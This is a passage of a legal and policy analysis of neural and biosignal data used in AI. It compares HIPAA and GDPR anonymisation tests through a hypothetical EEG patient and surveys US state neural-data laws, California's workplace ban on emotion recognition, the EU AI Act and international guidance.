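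His objection has some merit, since a doctor who overrides a program may be the one who is wrong, and a labour official would have trouble telling. But without specific protection, a doctor may find it safer to follow the program. If a patient suffers after she overrides it, her employer can ask why she ignored a system it had paid for, whereas if she had followed it, she could say that she did what everyone else does. Existing employment and malpractice rules still apply, but AB 1979 doesn't settle which choice would leave her worse off.

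A second law signed that day, Senate Bill 503, may do more to help hospitals judge a program before they buy it. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, developers must describe the types of training data they used, how they evaluated the system and any known or foreseeable risk of biased results. If they have demographic information, they must also say how representative the training data was. Hospitals and developers must both take reasonable steps to reduce biased effects.

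A hospital could use these documents to check whether the developer tested the program on patients whose recordings weren't used to train it, how many false alarms it raised per day, and whether anyone had tried it in another hospital. The law requires only high-level summaries of the training data, which can easily leave out how the developer divided the recordings between training and testing, so a careful buyer would ask for that information in the contract.

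## What do laws and international rules protect?

Privacy laws mostly protect information about identifiable people, so most of them don't apply if a developer can show that a recording no longer identifies anyone. US health law and EU law have different tests for this, so an EEG recording with no name attached can count as de-identified under US health law and as personal data under EU law. Some US states and international bodies have also written rules specifically for neural data, but few of the international rules are legally binding.

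### One EEG under two laws

The privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 US health law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. The simpler way is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, hospital numbers and exact dates. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small.

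If a US hospital had recorded Maria Keller's EEG, the file would probably meet the checklist once the hospital had deleted these details. The list includes biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints. The rule doesn't mention brain or heart recordings, though someone could argue that an EEG is also a biometric identifier. Under government guidance from 2012, a hospital can know about research on re-identification without having "actual knowledge" that a particular file identifies someone, so studies that match recordings to people don't settle whether the file qualifies. The second method could be stricter, because an expert would have to take those studies into account. Once the EEG counts as de-identified, HIPAA no longer limits who may use it, sell it or train a model on it.

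The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such checklist. A recording is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains how to apply this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation on the draft ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the chance of identification doesn't have to be zero for data to be anonymous, but it must be insignificant in practice, given the cost and time required and the technology and other information available.

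Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025, in a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. The SRB had replaced shareholders' names with codes and sent their comments to the firm Deloitte without mentioning this in its privacy statement, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*. The court held that such comments might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify who wrote them. Chiara (2025) calls this the "relative approach".

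The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to tell shareholders that Deloitte would receive their comments, even if Deloitte could not tell who wrote them, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them. By the same reasoning, a European hospital that plans to share new EEGs must tell patients who will receive them, even if no recipient could identify the patients.

| Who holds Maria Keller's EEG, without her name | Under HIPAA's checklist | Under EU law |
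|---|---|---|
| The hospital, which kept the key to her code | De-identified, if the key stays secret | Personal |
| A contractor running a model for the hospital | De-identified | Personal, because the contractor acts for the hospital |
| An independent laboratory with strict access controls | De-identified | Possibly anonymous |
| Anyone, after open publication | De-identified | Personal if a likely user could match it to her |

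HIPAA usually doesn't apply to a company that records a user's EEG with its own headband and stores it under the user's account. Under EU law, though, the recording is plainly personal data.

### Applying the European test

The EDPB draft sets out three criteria for anonymity. Data that meet all three count as anonymous, but failing one only means that the holder has to assess the data further.

The **no record isolation** criterion requires that no record contain a combination of values unique to one person. Maria Keller's EEG fails because twenty minutes from 19 channels at 200 samples a second comes to 4.56 million numbers, and no other patient's numbers would be the same. Practically every raw biosignal would fail for the same reason, so this criterion can't separate risky archives from safe ones.

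William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* summarises the **no linkage** requirement as meaning that nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. The draft suggests that measurements of a passing physiological state may meet this requirement if many patients have similar values. An EEG fits that description only partly because, although it changes from day to day, programs can still match most people in a small group across sessions.

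The **no inference** condition requires that nobody can use the record, rather than general knowledge, to draw a conclusion about an identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests. Finding signs of epilepsy in Maria Keller's EEG would be such an inference if the holder could also work out whose EEG it was.

Whether recordings count as anonymous therefore depends mainly on linkage. A laboratory that keeps EEGs on a secure system and has no named recordings to compare them with could reasonably argue that they are anonymous in its hands. That claim is much harder to defend for a large open ECG archive. Under the draft, an attack counts as effective even if it works on only one person, provided the attacker can tell which result to trust. Scagnetto's method met this condition by keeping only confident matches, and it made few errors, although every person in that test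 was certain to be in the archive.

Signed data use agreements give archives only limited help. The EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, and accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical protection. It also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in a dataset. If even one person remains identifiable, the holder must generally treat the whole dataset as personal data, unless it handles that person's record separately.

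These rules allow research, but anyone who holds personal data needs a legal basis for using it. For health data, they must also meet a further condition, such as explicit consent or a research provision in law. Calling the data "de-identified" doesn't remove these duties, and the European Data Protection Board says organisations shouldn't use that word if people are still identifiable.

The same approach can apply to a trained model. If a model trained with Maria Keller's EEG supports a conclusion about her that the same model retrained without her EEG does not, the first model contains information about her. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

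The European Commission has proposed changing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, a recording would not become personal data for one holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A laboratory could then treat an EEG as anonymous even if it might pass the file to a headset maker that could identify the person by comparing it with a named recording. Under the EDPB draft, the EEG would be personal data for the laboratory if such a transfer were reasonably likely.

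*Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the Commission's approach in a text of 20 February 2026. The EDPB also opposed the change, which was still pending in July 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*. Developers who share European recordings would be unwise to rely on the change.

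### Four state laws on neural data

HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so US consumer headsets mostly fall under state law. Colorado was the first state to classify neural data as "sensitive data" in its privacy law (Browning, 2025, *On the Same Wavelength*). California, Montana and Connecticut followed.

| State | In force since | Does EMG count as neural? | Does inferred data count as neural? | Consent | Research |
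|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Probably | Not addressed | Required in advance | Exempt |
| California | January 2025 | Probably | Not if inferred from non-neural information | Not required in advance, but people can limit some uses | Exempt |
| Montana | October 2025 | Probably not | Not if it describes physical effects such as breathing | Express, and separate for sharing with others | Exempt |
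| Connecticut | July 2026 | No | Not addressed | Required in advance | Exempt |

The research exemptions cover studies that follow federal rules on human participants. A company that analyses its customers' EEGs to improve a product might not qualify.

The laws differ most on signals from outside the brain. Inside Privacy quotes California's definition, which covers information from "measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system". An EMG wristband probably falls within this definition, because muscles respond to peripheral nerves, though a manufacturer could still argue that muscle activity is non-neural information. Montana's law excludes "motor activity", and Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. A wristband that could pick up someone's typing may be recording neural data under Colorado's law but not under Connecticut's.

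ECG and PPG measure the heart and blood flow, so they are unlikely to count as neural data in any of the four states. Other rules on health or biometric data may protect them.

Colorado's law protects neural data as a type of biological data, a category that covers only data a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. A company that uses EEG to score customers' concentration, but never to recognise them, could argue that the neural data provision doesn't apply.

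California's law is broader, but it lets companies collect neural data without opt-in consent. Customers can then tell a company to limit certain uses. In September 2026 the governor vetoed a bill that would have banned the sale of sensitive information such as location and biometric data. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quotes him calling the ban "a step too far".

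State privacy laws also generally exclude de-identified data. California's test is closer to Europe's than to HIPAA's checklist. The company must not reasonably be able to link the data to a particular consumer, and it must publicly promise not to try. Removing names and email addresses from headband recordings before training a model might not meet this test if the company still had other named recordings of the same customers.

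Legislators in other states have considered similar bills. Yaeger (2026), writing about Minnesota's efforts, lists constitutional barriers among the fundamental challenges to regulating neural privacy. Free speech protections may be one such barrier. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records, partly because it singled out marketing. A neural data law that let only some companies use recordings could face a similar challenge.

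### What the federal government can do

As of November 2026, the US still has no comprehensive federal privacy law (Antonopoulos, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including misuse of neural data, and its rule on reporting breaches of health data probably applies too. But it has to judge unfair or deceptive practices case by case. The FTC would have a strong case against a headset maker that promised never to share EEGs and then sold them, but a weaker one if the company had disclosed the sale in its terms, even if few customers had read them.

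In September 2025, three Democratic senators announced the MIND Act, which would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend rules. The study would also cover related signals, such as heart rate and eye movements, that can reveal mental states. The bill would not itself give headset users new rights over their recordings. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

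### California's workplace law

AB 1883, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to do either of two things:

- recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state;
- collect neural data.

The first ban applies whatever the tool measures, so it would cover software that infers anger from a voice or anxiety from a pulse, as well as a headband that detects either emotion. The second applies even if the employer never analyses the recordings for emotion. It defines neural data almost exactly as California's consumer law does, so it includes data from the peripheral nerves but not information inferred from non-neural sources.

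This leaves some gaps, because attention and tiredness aren't clearly emotional states. An employer may still be able to estimate them with a camera, but could not collect EEG with an AI tool for the same purpose unless the safety clause allows it.

That clause is hard to interpret. Under it, the bans don't stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the prohibited uses. HR Dive reported before the signing that the law would permit tools used to ensure safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) read the bill more strictly, as allowing safety tools only if they avoid both prohibited uses.

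A mining company that gives drivers EEG headbands to detect fatigue could keep using them under the first reading but not the second. The first reading fits the word order better, because "or otherwise" seems to separate safety from other permitted uses, but the second better fits the law's purpose, since the first would let an employer call almost any monitoring a safety measure. Until a court or the state's Labor Commissioner decides which reading is correct, a cautious company would instead use a camera that detects closing eyes.

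The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers private and public employers. It exempts some aircraft, space and defence work, but only where a federal law or contract makes the monitoring reasonably necessary. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it and seek court orders. Employees can recover a penalty, though the law is less clear about whether they can sue on their own.

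The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and Barnes & Thornburg note that the total depends on how officials count violations. If a company put prohibited headbands on 200 drivers, it would owe at most $100,000 if officials counted one violation per driver, but up to $25 million if they counted one per driver for each of 250 shifts. The smaller penalty might not deter a large company, but the larger one probably would.

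### Europe's ban on reading emotions at work

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, which includes physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. A system that infers anger from EEG or heart rate would therefore count, as would one that infers it from a face.

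| | California's AB 1883 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ban applies | Workplaces | Workplaces and schools |
| Inferring emotions | Banned | Banned |
| Collecting EEG without inferring emotions | Banned if an AI surveillance tool does it | Not banned by this rule |
| Safety | Unclear whether it permits the banned uses | Explicit exception |
| Fatigue | Not clearly an emotion | Not an emotion |
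| Highest penalty | $500 per violation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |

The Act's explanatory text excludes detecting fatigue in pilots and drivers from emotion recognition. A European trucking company could therefore use an EEG fatigue headband without breaking this ban, although it would still need to comply with the GDPR. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidance includes, as an example of a prohibited practice, a school using emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention. Scoring schoolchildren's concentration, as in the Jinhua project, would therefore be difficult to do legally in the EU.

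Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, they require testing, documentation and human oversight. A shop, for example, could try to estimate customers' moods if it met these requirements and had a legal basis for using their data.

### International texts

Four international texts published since November 2025 deal with neural data more broadly, and none of them gives an individual a right to sue.

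UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 5 November 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) explains that the Recommendation contains no enforceable prohibitions and sets shared standards that countries can write into their own laws. The DPO Centre's *Life Sciences Newsletter* (2025) says that it "entered into force" a week after its adoption, a phrase that could wrongly suggest a binding treaty. *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* also warns that informed consent may not be enough where a program infers a person's mental state.

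The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, is drafting guidelines on how an existing data protection treaty applies to neural data. Its *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) define neural data as all personal data derived from the brain or nervous system. Under the draft, governments and companies should assess both what a recording contains and what someone is likely to infer from it, including emotions, intentions and future illness. The guidelines wouldn't be binding by themselves. The existing treaty, Convention 108, binds more than 50 countries, but the draft relies mostly on a modernised version, which in 2025 still needed a few more ratifications to take effect.

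In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argued that rules on data aren't enough. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, focuses on the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse recordings. This broader focus suits foundation models, because a rule about one dataset may have little effect once other developers have a published model trained on it. The group acknowledges that many of the abilities it discusses are unevenly developed, so some of its concerns are about the future.

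The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, took a more practical approach in October 2026. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the OECD's paper drew on input from 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. Most of them said it was unclear how the law classifies their data, and how medical device, AI and privacy rules fit together. The OECD paper recommends clearer classification and responsibilities for each company that handles the data, and common standards for sharing it securely.

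Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, pointed out that the companies reported contact with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Sixteen companies can't represent the whole industry, but this suggests that some developers think of neural data mainly as a product safety matter.

| Text | Status | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
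| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted in November 2025 | No |
| Council of Europe guidelines | Draft of February 2026 | No, though countries must follow the treaty behind them |
| European Group on Ethics statement | Published in September 2026 | No |
| OECD paper | Published in October 2026 | No |

The UN Secretary-General's October 2026 report on neurotechnology in the justice system is advisory. Advisory texts can still influence the law, because legislators copy definitions from them and judges sometimes cite them. The UK's data protection regulator is preparing guidance on neurodata and hopes to publish a draft for consultation in early 2027, LaCasse reports.

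### The Emotiv ruling and other enforcement

The best-known court decision on consumer brain data is still the one against Emotiv, which José Muñoz of Harvard describes in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Muñoz contributed to a brief supporting the plaintiff, Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator who used Emotiv's EEG headset with a free licence. Girardi couldn't get his own recordings unless he paid for a "Pro" licence, but the company could share them with others and keep them in its cloud even after he deleted his account.

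Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour in August 2023. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and asked health and customs authorities to check whether the headset met Chilean rules. Two years earlier, Chile had amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information derived from it.

The ruling shows that a court can protect a headset user without proof that anyone misused the recordings or learned something private from them. But it concerned one customer, and Chilean courts don't have to follow it in later cases. It also gave him no control over what models might already have learned from his data.

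There is no well-known case of a US or European regulator punishing a company specifically for misusing EEG. That may be partly because the state laws are new and the market is small. Customers also can't easily find out that a company has trained a model on their recordings, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that companies follow the rules.

### Does neural data need its own category?

Legal scholars disagree about whether laws should single out neural data or restrict harmful uses of any data. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient. He objects that many state laws define neural data too narrowly because they leave out the peripheral nervous system. His more fundamental objection is that companies can learn a great deal about a person's mind from data unrelated to the nervous system, so even a perfect definition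 of neural data would leave mental privacy at risk. He wants legislators to rethink how the law regulates personal data in general.

The evidence on heart rate, gaze and voice supports his second point. For many commercial purposes, search histories and messages would probably reveal more about someone's worries than a few minutes of scalp EEG.

Muñoz would regulate neural data according to its use, partly out of concern for basic researchers, who face different definitions in different states when they collect and share recordings. A rule based on use could leave a university's sleep study alone but restrict an insurer that used the same EEGs to look for early dementia. It would also still apply after a recording moved between organisations, which matters when developers pool data from dozens of sources.

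One argument for a separate legal category for neural data is the speed of the technology. Pauzauskie, Genser and Yuste (2024), in *Protecting Neural Data Privacy*, argue that neurotechnology has outpaced regulation at every level, and count some 30 consumer devices. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) argues that legislatures should write specific rules for neural information, as they have for genetic information, because general privacy law often protects the mind inadequately.

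Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist who helped found the Neurorights Foundation, told The Record that decoding someone's mental activity would expose everything they are, including their memories and imagination. Researchers have not come close to doing this with scalp EEG, so his argument is a poor reason to treat today's headbands differently from smartwatches, though it is a better reason to treat implants differently.

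A stronger argument for a separate category is that it can require consent when data is collected, which gives people some protection before anyone knows what the recording will reveal. A rule on use can restrict only the uses that legislators think of, whereas a company can store raw EEG for years and analyse it with later models. A consent rule is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a headset maker asked its customers for permission but would struggle to find out which inferences the company was making on its own servers.

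The table compares a law like Connecticut's with an imagined law that restricts inferences about people's mental states and private messages.

| What a company does | Law on neural data | Law on uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stores customers' EEGs without analysing them | Requires consent | Probably has no effect yet |
| Infers stress from EEG | Requires consent | Restricts it |
| Infers stress from heart rate | Doesn't treat it as neural data | Restricts it |
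| Reads typing from an EMG wristband | Doesn't treat it as neural data | Restricts it |

Legislators have good reason to combine the two approaches, because each covers something the other misses. AB 1883 already combines them for workplaces by banning both the collection of neural data and the inference of emotions from any source. US genetic law is also less of a pure category rule than the comparison suggests, because the main federal statute, from 2008, protects genetic information chiefly by restricting what employers and health insurers may do with it.

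The Council of Europe's October 2025 draft placed all neural data among the special categories that need extra protection. The February 2026 version says only that neural data may qualify in many cases, and tells countries to also consider the inferences likely to be drawn from it. This change gives researchers more flexibility, but it also makes it easier for companies to argue that their recordings aren't sensitive.

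A privacy law may not protect the EEGs already in public archives, whether it regulates a category of data or a use, because most such laws stop applying once data counts as de-identified. For Maria Keller, a stricter test of de-identification could matter more than a new definition of neural data.
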